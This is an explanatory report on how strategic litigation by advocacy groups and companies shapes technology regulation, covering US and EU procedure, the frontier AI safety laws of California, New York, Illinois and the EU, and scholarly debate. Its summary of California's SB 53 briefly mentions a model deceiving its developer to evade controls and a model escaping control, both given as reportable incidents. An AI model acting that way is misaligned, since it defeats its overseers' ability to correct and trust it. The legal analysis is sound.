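# How strategic litigation by advocacy groups shapes technology regulation

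## What strategic litigation is and how a technology case proceeds

Strategic litigation means using a lawsuit to change law or policy beyond the interests of the parties to it. An ordinary plaintiff wants money, or wants a company to stop doing something, and will usually settle once the offer is good enough. A strategic litigant wants a ruling that affects other people, documents the other side would otherwise keep secret, or public attention, and may refuse a generous settlement to get them. In technology, the practice goes back to the early 1990s, when new non-profit groups in the United States began suing federal agencies over computer seizures and export controls on encryption. Similar groups have since gone to court over surveillance, personal data, social media and, most recently, AI.

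Scholars and funders define strategic litigation by its purpose. Kris van der Pas's book chapter *Strategic Litigation* describes it as legal action that aims at legal, political or social change beyond the individual case, and that a group may pursue instead of lobbying and protest or alongside them. *Our Strategic Framework for 2026–2030*, from the Digital Freedom Fund, which pays for digital rights cases, contains almost the same definition. By this definition, the court papers in a strategic case may look no different from those in an ordinary one, and an industry body that sues to strike down a regulation for all its members is also a strategic litigant.

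Strategic litigation is easily confused with filing amicus briefs and with lobbying. An amicus brief is a written argument that someone who is not a party files to inform or persuade the court. It costs far less than a lawsuit, but its author cannot appeal, settle or ask for a remedy. Lobbying is directed at legislators and officials, and organisations that litigate often lobby too. Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, all advocacy groups, sponsored SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the Computer & Communications Industry Association among those opposing it unless amended. That association had earlier sued Florida and Texas over their social media laws.

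A lost lawsuit can leave a precedent that hurts people who had no say in bringing the case, a risk that lobbying does not carry. ALT Advisory's *Strategic Litigation Toolkit*, a handbook for digital rights lawyers, therefore tells them to ask before filing whether a defeat could set a harmful precedent. It also warns that obligations to funders can push a group into court too early.

### Who brings the cases

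General civil liberties groups work on technology as one field among many. The best known is the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), founded in 1920. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down a federal ban on sending "indecent" material to minors online.

Digital rights groups work on technology full time, but their methods and resources vary widely. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), founded in 1990, supplies lawyers for constitutional cases such as the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption export rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) in Washington relies heavily on freedom of information suits to force agencies to release records. The Vienna organisation noyb, led by the Austrian privacy lawyer Max Schrems, mostly files complaints with data protection regulators. Digital Rights Ireland, which had an EU directive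 struck down in 2014, has no staff or office, van der Pas notes; its members include practising lawyers and legal academics.

Free speech groups bring technology cases under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech from government restriction. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) spent two decades on campus cases before expanding its work in 2022. In 2023 it won a court order blocking a New York law that required social networks to publish policies on hateful posts. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University sued President Trump in 2017 for blocking critics on Twitter. It won on appeal, but the Supreme Court threw out the ruling in 2021, after Trump had left office and the dispute had become moot.

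NetChoice, a trade association funded by member companies that have included Google and Meta, has sued many states over laws on content moderation and children's use of social media. It relies on the same doctrines as the civil liberties groups and cites precedents they won, including *Reno*.

Some newer litigation groups, such as Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), focus on harm from AI itself. Most of the older US groups ask courts to remove something the government has imposed. A group that wants AI companies to face more limits has to ask for something different, and US procedure makes that harder, starting with the rules on who may sue.

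### A constitutional challenge in the United States

Two cases from 2021 show how such litigation usually proceeds. After Florida and Texas each passed a law restricting how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association challenged both laws in court.

The lawyers first look for a plaintiff whom the law plainly burdens and who will stay with the case for years. The state itself is normally immune from suit in federal court, so the plaintiff sues the official who would enforce the law. The Florida case became *Moody v. NetChoice* because Ashley Moody was the state's attorney general. The plaintiff normally files in a federal court in that state, and appeals go to the circuit that covers it, which is the Eleventh for Florida and the Fifth for Texas. When several states pass similar laws, a national organisation can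 therefore first challenge the law whose appeal will go to friendlier judges.

Next the plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A credible threat of enforcement is enough, so a company can challenge a new law without first breaking it and being fined. An association may sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued alone. Advocacy groups that the challenged policy does not affect have more difficulty establishing standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) the Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing for itself by spending money to oppose a policy. As a result, a company that must obey a technology law can nearly always challenge it, while a citizen who thinks the law too weak usually has no injury that a court will recognise. People who want stricter rules often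 appear in these cases only as amici.

Plaintiffs then usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the case is still under way. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) they must show four things:

1. They are likely to win in the end.
2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships favours them.
4. The order is in the public interest.

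In speech cases, the first factor, likelihood of success, largely decides the outcome. The Supreme Court has treated even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom as irreparable harm since 1976, and the last two factors merge when the government is the opponent. In both social media cases, the judge blocked the state's law the day before it was due to take effect. Such an order rests on a prediction about who will win, and a final judgment may come later or not at all.

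A plaintiff can ask the court to hold a law invalid in general, which is a facial challenge, or invalid only for that plaintiff in the circumstances of the case, which is an as-applied challenge. The usual standard for a facial challenge is nearly impossible to meet, because the plaintiff must show that the law has no valid applications. In First Amendment cases, the plaintiff need only show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional relative to its legitimate ones. The plaintiff must still work out everything the law covers, which is difficult when the law is new and no one has enforced it.

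To judge whether the plaintiff is likely to win, the court must also decide how demanding a test to apply, and this choice often settles the outcome. A law that singles out speech for its content faces strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and narrowly tailored means. Few laws pass this test, and California's ban on selling violent video games to minors failed it in 2011. A law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires that the law serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court applied this test in January 2025 when it upheld the federal law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the US market. Rules that govern only conduct need little more than a rational reason, so governments try to argue that a law regulates conduct and challengers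 that it regulates speech. Separate tests apply to laws that compel a company to disclose facts.

Either side can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately. In 2022 the Eleventh Circuit kept most of the Florida injunction in place and the Fifth Circuit threw out the Texas one, and the conflict brought both cases to the Supreme Court. In July 2024 the justices set aside both appellate rulings and sent the cases back, because neither court had examined the full range of what the laws covered, as a facial challenge requires. After three years, the litigation had produced important language about platforms' speech rights but no final decision on either statute.

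A plaintiff who wins gets a declaration that the law is invalid and an injunction against enforcing it, but rarely any money. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges have had little room to extend an injunction further than the plaintiffs need. One company's victory may therefore leave its competitors bound by the law, which is a reason to sue through an association. Courts can also strike down one clause and leave the rest in force. Many cases never reach a final judgment because the legislature amends or repeals the law after a judge blocks it. Advocates can count that as a success, but they lose the lawyers' fees that winning civil rights plaintiffs can normally recover. The Supreme Court held in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025) that a preliminary injunction alone does not entitle plaintiffs to those fees.

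### The European route

A private group can rarely take an EU law straight to the Court of Justice of the European Union, because the court's test for direct actions requires the measure to affect the applicant individually. Van der Pas groups the conditions for strategic litigation into three: access to the courts, rights that a court can enforce, and judges receptive to the claims. By these criteria, the EU does badly on access and fairly well on the other two.

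A plaintiff can instead sue in a national court, argue that a national or EU measure breaches EU law, and ask the judge to refer the question to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Only the Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid, so a national judge who doubts that an EU law is valid has to refer the question. The plaintiff cannot force a judge to have such doubts, but van der Pas reports that expertise in EU law improves a litigant's chances of getting a reference. National rules on who may sue also matter. The Irish courts let Digital Rights Ireland proceed on behalf of the public without an individual victim as plaintiff, which not every member state allows. Its case began in 2006 and ended in 2014, when the Court of Justice declared invalid the directive that made internet providers store customers' data for six months to two years.

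A complaint to a data protection authority is a cheaper way to start a case than a lawsuit. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone can complain about the handling of their own data, a non-profit can act for them, and a complainant who disagrees with the regulator's decision can take the regulator to court. Schrems began his first major case this way, under the law that preceded the GDPR, by complaining to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The regulator declined to investigate, and the Irish High Court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which in 2015 struck down the agreement that had permitted such transfers.

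### What the AI safety laws require

Future AI cases will concern very recent laws. By October 2026, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois had enacted oversight laws for frontier AI, the most capable and expensive models. In the EU, the AI Act covers the same companies. The three state laws share most of their wording. Each covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on "large" developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

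| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; safety framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
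| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California acted first, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. All frontier developers, not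 just large ones, must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

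The legislature left the substance of the framework to the companies. The Assembly committee's analysis calls the approach "very light-touch" and notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. The state can punish a developer for failing to make a required disclosure, making a materially misleading statement, missing a report, or failing to follow its own framework. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company above the computing threshold has duties under the Act but faces no fine for breaching them.

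New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act took longer to reach its final form. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite brought the thresholds into line with California's and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also went beyond California by letting a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, and by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement works more like registration than licensing, because the final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general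 business law* (2026), gives the office no grounds for refusing a statement.

Illinois followed with its own law on July 6, 2026, despite what *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as strong opposition from the Trump administration to state regulation of AI developers. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit of large developers, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53 to placate opponents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

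Advocacy groups can enforce little in any of the three states, because only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and New York's Act expressly rules out private suits. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, which prevents the kind of information suit that EPIC specialises in, though the public will get yearly anonymised summaries. The exception is California, where SB 53 protects employees who report dangers and lets those who suffer retaliation sue and recover legal fees, so a group could represent a whistleblower.

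The EU rules are broader. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers send their safety plans privately to the regulator. *What They Are Saying*, from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, stresses this difference between the Act and his bill.

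Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission has also opened a complaint channel under Article 85 of the AI Act, which gives outsiders a route that the American statutes lack. Any person or organisation can use it to report a suspected breach in the areas that the AI Office alone supervises, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

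## Four views of what these lawsuits achieve

People who study or bring technology cases disagree about what the cases achieve, so they expect different things from the courts on AI laws. Free speech groups and libertarian think tanks argue that courts are a real check on government and will rightly strike down overbroad AI rules. Political scientists who follow Gerald Rosenberg argue that courts seldom change policy without help from elected politicians. Several First Amendment scholars say companies now use precedents won by civil liberties groups to escape ordinary regulation. Groups that sue technology companies say lawsuits can produce rules where a legislature has stalled. Some organisations fit more than one of these groups. The Knight Institute, for example, sues officials who restrict speech and also defends laws that make AI companies disclose information.

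### Courts as a check on overbroad laws

EFF describes its history largely through court victories that later protected users of newer technologies. In 1990 the Secret Service seized computers and private emails from Steve Jackson Games, a small Texas publisher. EFF backed the publisher's lawsuit and credits it with establishing that email deserves at least as much protection as telephone calls. EFF also credits Bernstein's case with establishing that computer code is speech.

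This account assumes that a right won for one medium carries over to the next, and the Supreme Court has largely agreed. In *Reno* it refused to treat the internet like broadcasting, which the government may regulate more heavily. When it struck down California's video game law in 2011, it wrote that the basic principles of free speech do not vary with the medium.

The fullest application of this reasoning to AI is Inserra (2026), *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. It followed a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed against Colorado in April 2026 over a law against algorithmic discrimination. Users decide what to ask an AI tool to create, and developers decide what data to train the model on, how to weight different kinds of information and what the model should refuse to do. Inserra considers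 these decisions equivalent to a newspaper editor's choice of opinion pieces. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about who could march in a Boston parade, the Supreme Court held that speakers keep their First Amendment rights even when they combine many voices without one particular message. The Court relied on *Hurley* in *Moody*, and Inserra concludes that the Constitution protects technology companies' expressive decisions too.

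Inserra then argues that Colorado was taking sides. The law exempts discrimination meant "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so a developer would risk punishment for output that favours one side of a political dispute but not the other. In *Chiles* (2026), the Supreme Court had just ruled 8–1 against Colorado's ban on conversion therapy as applied to a counsellor's conversations with clients. Inserra also argues that Colorado can already prosecute people who use AI to break the law, and that developers who must prevent every output the state might call discriminatory will block lawful speech to be safe. Inserra adds that a conservative state could pass the same kind of law with the opposite preferences, and quotes Greg Lukianoff, the head of FIRE, who calls AI systems "in an important sense, the new libraries".

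NetChoice made the broadest version of the claim in a statement supporting xAI's suit: "Every stage of AI development involves subjective, protected editorial judgments." If courts accepted that in full, a rule requiring developers to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons might face strict scrutiny, because deciding how to test and what to change would count as protected editorial judgments.

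The comparison with a newspaper is the weak point, because an editor reads an article before printing it, while a developer sees almost none of what a model writes and often cannot predict it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a company still expresses anything when it hands moderation decisions to an AI tool. The library comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions about history, but it fits less well with the systems Colorado's law was aimed at, which help decide who gets a job or a loan.

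The political scientist Charles Epp questions how much constitutions and judges contribute to the expansion of rights. In *The Rights Revolution* (1998), he compared the United States, Britain, India and Canada and concluded that rights expand in court when litigants have a "support structure" of advocacy organisations, capable lawyers and money. India had a written bill of rights and, from the late 1970s, senior judges eager to hear public interest cases, but its rights revolution stayed weak because few organisations could afford to bring one case after another. In Canada, rights cases began to increase before the country adopted its Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982. On Epp's account, EFF's victories owe as much to the existence of EFF as to the First Amendment. AI developers already have a support structure, since they can pay for years of litigation out of ordinary revenue.

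### Courts seldom change policy alone

Rosenberg's *The Hollow Hope*, which first appeared in 1991 and reached its third edition in 2023, is the standard case against relying on courts. Rosenberg asks whether they can produce "significant social reform", meaning policy change with nationwide impact for large groups of people. A lawsuit that reforms one agency does not count. In a review of the first edition, the political scientist Lee Epstein (1991) sets out the three constraints that, in Rosenberg's view, usually stop courts from achieving it:

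1. Constitutional rights are limited, so judges cannot hear or act on many reform claims.
2. Judges are not independent enough of the other branches of government.
3. Courts lack the tools to develop good policies and carry them out.

A court can overcome these constraints only if there is ample precedent, substantial support in Congress and the executive, and either some public support or little public opposition. It must also be the case that either somebody rewards compliance or punishes defiance, or a market can carry out the ruling, or the officials responsible want to comply and find the court order useful.

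Rosenberg's main example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation. Ten years later, only about one Black child in a hundred in the South attended school with white children. That share rose after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and a 1965 education law, and federal officials began to threaten to cut funding for segregated schools. Rosenberg accepts that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion ruling, had a larger effect, because private clinics could carry it out without waiting for officials. But doctors had already performed nearly 600,000 legal abortions in 1972.

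In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, a reply to critics, Rosenberg also predicted that if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe*, the number of legal abortions would fall only modestly in the long run, even in the worst case for abortion rights supporters. The Court overturned *Roe* in 2022. Legal abortions nearly stopped in the states that banned them, but the national total rose to more than a million in 2023, according to the Guttmacher Institute. The theory did well on the national total, but that total does not show how the bans affected women in states such as Texas.

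Rosenberg's strongest practical argument is that lawsuits take money and people that a movement could use for organising, and that a symbolic victory can persuade supporters that the work is finished. He says that the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) put nearly all its effort into litigation, and that the victory in *Roe* demobilised the abortion rights movement. Simon (1992) reviewed the book in *"The Long Walk Home" to Politics*, when conservatives had come to dominate the Supreme Court, and thought it a sobering account of a generation in which liberals had gone to court instead of into politics. A digital rights group with a dozen lawyers and no grassroots members has made the same choice, though perhaps for lack of an alternative.

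Rosenberg concedes that court rulings have changed national life in some areas, including product liability and the interpretation of disability law, and that judges can preserve the status quo and obstruct change by striking down a statute. A company that challenges an AI safety law is asking for that kind of ruling. A state can obey an injunction by doing nothing, and companies need no encouragement to take advantage of being freed from the law. Rosenberg's constraints weigh much more heavily on a plaintiff who asks a judge to impose safety duties on an unwilling company and supervise its compliance for years.

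Interest groups may be no better at winning than other litigants. *Debunking the Myth of Interest Group Invincibility in the Courts* (Epstein and Rowland, 1991) compared federal district court cases that a group had backed with matched cases that no group had backed, and found that groups were no more likely to win. This casts serious doubt on the long-held scholarly view that groups rarely lose to ordinary opponents, but the study covers only trial courts. Groups that want to change the law may also pick cases that existing precedent disfavours, so they could be more skilled than their equal rate of success suggests.

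Amicus briefs look more effective, at least in the Supreme Court. Collins (2004), in *Friends of the Court*, found that they raise the chances of the side they support. Justices might count the organisations on each side as a rough measure of public opinion, or they might learn something from the briefs. Collins tested both explanations, and the evidence favoured learning. In *Webster*, a 1989 abortion case, 335 organisations signed briefs for one side and 85 for the other. Collins's findings imply that the number of signatories matters less than what the briefs add to the parties' own arguments. In a case about frontier AI, one clear explanation of how developers test for dangerous capabilities could influence the justices more than fifty signatures.

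Critics of Rosenberg say he leaves out much of what litigation does. Epstein found his evidence convincing overall but objected that he treated the precedents behind *Brown* as luck, when the NAACP's lawyers had spent years building them. Michael McCann's *Rights at Work* (1994) goes further in its study of the American campaign for equal pay between jobs of comparable worth, such as nursing and skilled trades. Federal courts had mostly rejected the legal theory by the mid-1980s, but McCann found that the lawsuits had raised women's expectations, drawn workers into unions and given negotiators a threat that won pay rises.

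Rosenberg respects McCann's work, but thinks it is hard to generalise from studies of single campaigns. He says he set out to write a book showing that courts have powerful indirect effects, but could not find them in opinion polls, press coverage or the accounts of civil rights activists. He suspects that many litigators talk about indirect effects only after a victory has failed to change anything. The two findings are compatible, because a lawsuit may help a union that can turn publicity into bargaining power and do little for a movement without such an organisation behind it.

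A movement can even gain from losing. In *Winning Through Losing* (2011), the law professor Douglas NeJaime argues that a defeat helps a group raise money, define itself, and tell legislators that the courts have left the problem to them. Teles (2007), in *Not So Hollow Hope*, gives the example of the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that lost a Supreme Court case in 2005 over a Connecticut city's power to take private homes for redevelopment. The institute used the defeat to build a national campaign, and more than 40 states changed their laws. Teles calls the change uneven but remarkably rapid, and thinks the institute could not have achieved it without the ritual of a Supreme Court case. An AI developer that fails to overturn a state safety law can likewise take the ruling to Congress and argue that only preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, will protect it.

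### Companies and the speech precedents

In 1976 lawyers from Public Citizen, the consumer group founded by Ralph Nader, persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices. They wanted to help patients find cheaper medicine. The ruling established that the First Amendment protects ordinary advertising. In 2011 data companies and drug manufacturers used the precedents that followed to defeat a Vermont law that stopped pharmacies from selling records of doctors' prescriptions for use in marketing.

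In *The New Lochner* (2016), the legal scholar Amanda Shanor attributes this reversal to a deliberate, business-led movement that worked for decades to write a libertarian reading of the First Amendment into the case law. Her title refers to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in the name of freedom of contract. Shanor's central point is that almost everything people do involves communication. If every rule that touches communication must pass a demanding test, judges can use free speech to strike down nearly any regulation, as earlier judges used freedom of contract.

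Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the comparison needs correcting. Her paper *The First Amendment's Real Lochner Problem* (2020) argues that the courts' main mistake was to treat government as the only threat to free speech. Judges who think this way protect a company from the state but ignore the company's own power over who gets heard. Shanor's argument suggests keeping more commercial activity outside the First Amendment, while Lakier's would let courts uphold some regulation because it serves free speech.

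The Knight First Amendment Institute takes a position close to Lakier's on transparency. California requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, and xAI sued to block the law. A trial judge refused to block it on First Amendment grounds, and the Institute filed an amicus brief asking the federal appeals court to uphold that decision. The Institute argued that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products, because such laws help people make informed decisions. It accepts much of what free speech groups say about editorial choice, but denies that having to disclose what went into a product is the same as having to publish someone else's opinion.

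For at least a century, companies that lost in the legislature have gone to court. Epstein (1992), in *A Longitudinal Examination of the Participation of Organized Interests*, describes how the National Consumers' League persuaded several states to limit working hours, after which employers organised to defeat the laws in court. The League then set up a committee that supplied lawyers to defend the laws. Epstein concludes that the losers in one branch of government move the fight to another, and their opponents have to follow. Digital rights groups that want AI regulation may therefore have to spend much of their time defending statutes, which most of them were not set up to do.

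Marc Galanter's article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) explains why companies may do better in that contest. It distinguishes people who go to court once, such as a tenant facing eviction, from "repeat players", such as a landlord or an insurer. Repeat players know the judges and procedures, spread their costs over many cases and can absorb some losses. They can also settle cases that might set a bad precedent and fight those that might set a good one. Over the years the law moves in their favour, even if every judge is fair. A trade association that challenges similar laws in ten states closely fits this description of a repeat player.

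Some evidence points the same way. In *The Influence of Business Groups as Amici on Judges*, McCall (2012) studied federal appeals from 1997 to 2002 and found that business groups, especially rich ones, accounted for most of the effect of amicus briefs on judges' votes. This is an undergraduate thesis, so the result deserves caution. McCall also found that organisations specialising in legal advocacy helped the appealing side, which fits Galanter's remedy that people with few resources can organise and become repeat players themselves. EFF and noyb are examples of such repeat players.

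Free speech advocates can fairly reply that the plaintiff's identity does not show that a ruling is wrong, and that a precedent won by a large company also protects a small publisher. Justice Elena Kagan, concurring in *Chiles*, wrote that it does not matter which side the state prefers, and Inserra uses this to argue that progressives too will one day need protection from conservative states' AI laws. To answer this, Shanor and Lakier would have to show that such benefits are rare, or that courts could protect publishers without also protecting companies from product rules. The *Moody* litigation is a good case to examine, since platforms, users and governments all claimed to be defending free speech.

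### Lawsuits as a way to get regulation

Groups that sue technology companies often believe that the necessary law already exists. noyb (short for "none of your business") was founded on the premise that Europe has strong privacy rights on paper but enforces them weakly. In 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could not correct the error. The complaint relied on the GDPR's existing requirement that personal data be accurate, so it did not need a new AI law.

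In its strategy for 2026–2030, the Digital Freedom Fund makes a general case for litigation. It argues that ordinary politics is an unreliable remedy because corporate power is concentrated and governments use surveillance technology themselves, and that court decisions, unlike campaigns, are binding and enforceable. Like McCann, the Fund also expects litigation to expose harm and raise public awareness. It acknowledges that cases take years and that even strong ones can lose momentum without long-term support, which is close to Epp's finding. It therefore offers funding over several years and follows each case from selection to the enforcement of the judgment.

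American law gives this view some support. Congress has often invited private plaintiffs to enforce its statutes, and the political scientist Sean Farhang, whose work McCall cites, calculated that private parties brought 97% of lawsuits to enforce federal law after 2000. Courts have also made rules when deciding damages claims. Rosenberg himself names asbestos, car safety and tobacco as fields in which lawsuits affected which products Americans could buy, what they cost and how safe they were.

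Tobacco litigation is the most encouraging example for AI safety advocates. In 1998 the largest cigarette makers settled claims by 46 states, agreeing to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in advertisements. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009. But state attorneys general brought those claims with their states' resources, to recover medical costs the states had already paid. Someone who fears a future AI catastrophe has no comparable past costs to recover. The tobacco companies also accepted the advertising limits in a settlement, so the example does not show that a court would have imposed them.

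Climate litigation is a closer match. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, requiring the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Emissions did fall by about that much, partly because of the pandemic. The judges acted on a future danger before most of the harm had occurred. But they could draw on an international scientific consensus about how large the cuts needed to be, and no such consensus yet exists for AI.

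LASST and Public Citizen want American courts to move in this direction on AI. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies under California's law against unfair business practices, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The case is pending. A win would be far outside what Rosenberg's conditions allow, because the plaintiffs have little precedent and no clear support from Congress or the president. McCann and NeJaime would also ask how the plaintiffs plan to use a loss.

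### Where the views part

EFF credits Bernstein's case with helping to free encryption from export rules. Someone persuaded by Rosenberg would ask whether business lobbying and the spread of the internet would have ended those rules anyway. The order of events and the reasons officials gave at the time for changing the rules can help to settle this.

People who see courts as a check on government assume that a judge will eventually decide whether the challenged practice is lawful. Many cases end earlier because the plaintiffs lack standing, the government claims secrecy, or the law changes. If that happens often in technology cases, the threat of litigation may matter more than rulings do.

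*Do victories last?* Schrems won a case against an agreement on data transfers in 2015 and another against its replacement in 2020. His wins show that a determined litigant can beat a government twice, but also that governments try again. NeJaime's work on defeat suggests that a court victory may give the losing side a cause to organise around.

Inserra expects speech precedents to benefit every speaker. Shanor and Galanter expect the benefits to go mostly to companies that can afford to litigate repeatedly. Judging between these views requires knowing what happened to users, small publishers and researchers after the cases, as well as who brought them.

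NetChoice would count rules on every stage of AI development as regulating speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute would give governments much more room to require accurate information about a product. Neither position settles how a court should treat a rule about the security of model weights, or one requiring a company to write and follow its own safety framework.

Public Citizen hopes that courts will impose safety duties that no legislature has passed. Rosenberg doubts that judges can carry out ambitious reforms alone, but he accepts that product liability has changed whole industries, so a series of damages awards after AI accidents would fit his theory.

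Most of the scholars wrote before any frontier AI law existed, so the table's forecasts extend their reasoning to rules they have not discussed.

| Source of the forecast | Limits on what models may produce | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Safety duties imposed by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserra and NetChoice | Courts strike down most of them | At risk if a developer must adopt the state's opinions | Courts refuse if the duty would restrict lawful output |
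| Rosenberg | Courts can block them, but legislatures with public support pass narrower versions | They change companies' conduct only if officials enforce them | Rare without support from elected politicians, except through damages for past harm |
| Shanor and Lakier | Companies win some cases that they should lose | Companies challenge even plain factual disclosures | Companies raise free speech as a defence |
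| Digital Freedom Fund, noyb and Public Citizen | Existing consumer and privacy law already supplies some limits | Advocates use the documents as evidence in new cases | Possible through sustained litigation, often by way of settlement |

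## Encryption: did lawsuits or politics end the export rules?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Soldiers, spies and diplomats were almost its only users until the 1970s, when university researchers published methods that anyone with a computer could use. American intelligence agencies relied on reading foreign communications, and foreign use of strong encryption made that harder. The government therefore controlled encryption software as a weapon, placing it on the United States Munitions List and requiring a State Department licence to export it.

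The controls affected Americans too, because few companies wanted to sell a strong product at home and a weaker one everywhere else. For much of the 1990s, ordinary software for export was limited to 40-bit keys. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. In *Stopping Science*, Banisar describes the export laws as one of several tools that agencies used to influence domestic policy.

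In January 2000 the US government removed most of its export controls on encryption. EFF gives much of the credit to Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit, while others credit the software industry, foreign competition and Congress.

### Bernstein's case

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the rules covered encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction absurd and wrote a short program, Snuffle, that turned any such function into an encryption method. The code left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything on its own. Bernstein wanted to publish it with an academic paper and instructions in English. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and required a licence for all three.

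Bernstein sued in February 1995. His *Acknowledgments* list Cindy Cohn, a lawyer in private practice, as unpaid lead counsel until she joined EFF in 2000. Four months into the case, the State Department conceded that the paper needed no licence. In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss the suit and held that source code is speech. That December she struck down the State Department's licensing rules as a prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before publishing. But President Clinton had just moved licensing of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules. Bernstein had to amend his complaint and win again in August 1997, and the injunction was on hold during the government's appeal.

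The government lost that appeal 2–1 in May 1999, in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for the majority, first considered whether source code, the text that programmers write, counts as expression. A computer cannot run source code until another program translates it, and Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly. Fletcher replied that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not allow officials to license speech.

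The opinion then turned to the licensing system. Officials decided case by case whether an export was consistent with national security and foreign policy. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court had allowed licensing of speech only under three conditions:

1. The restraint lasts for a short, fixed time.
2. The applicant can get a prompt decision from a court.
3. The censor has to go to court to stop the speech, and has to prove the case there.

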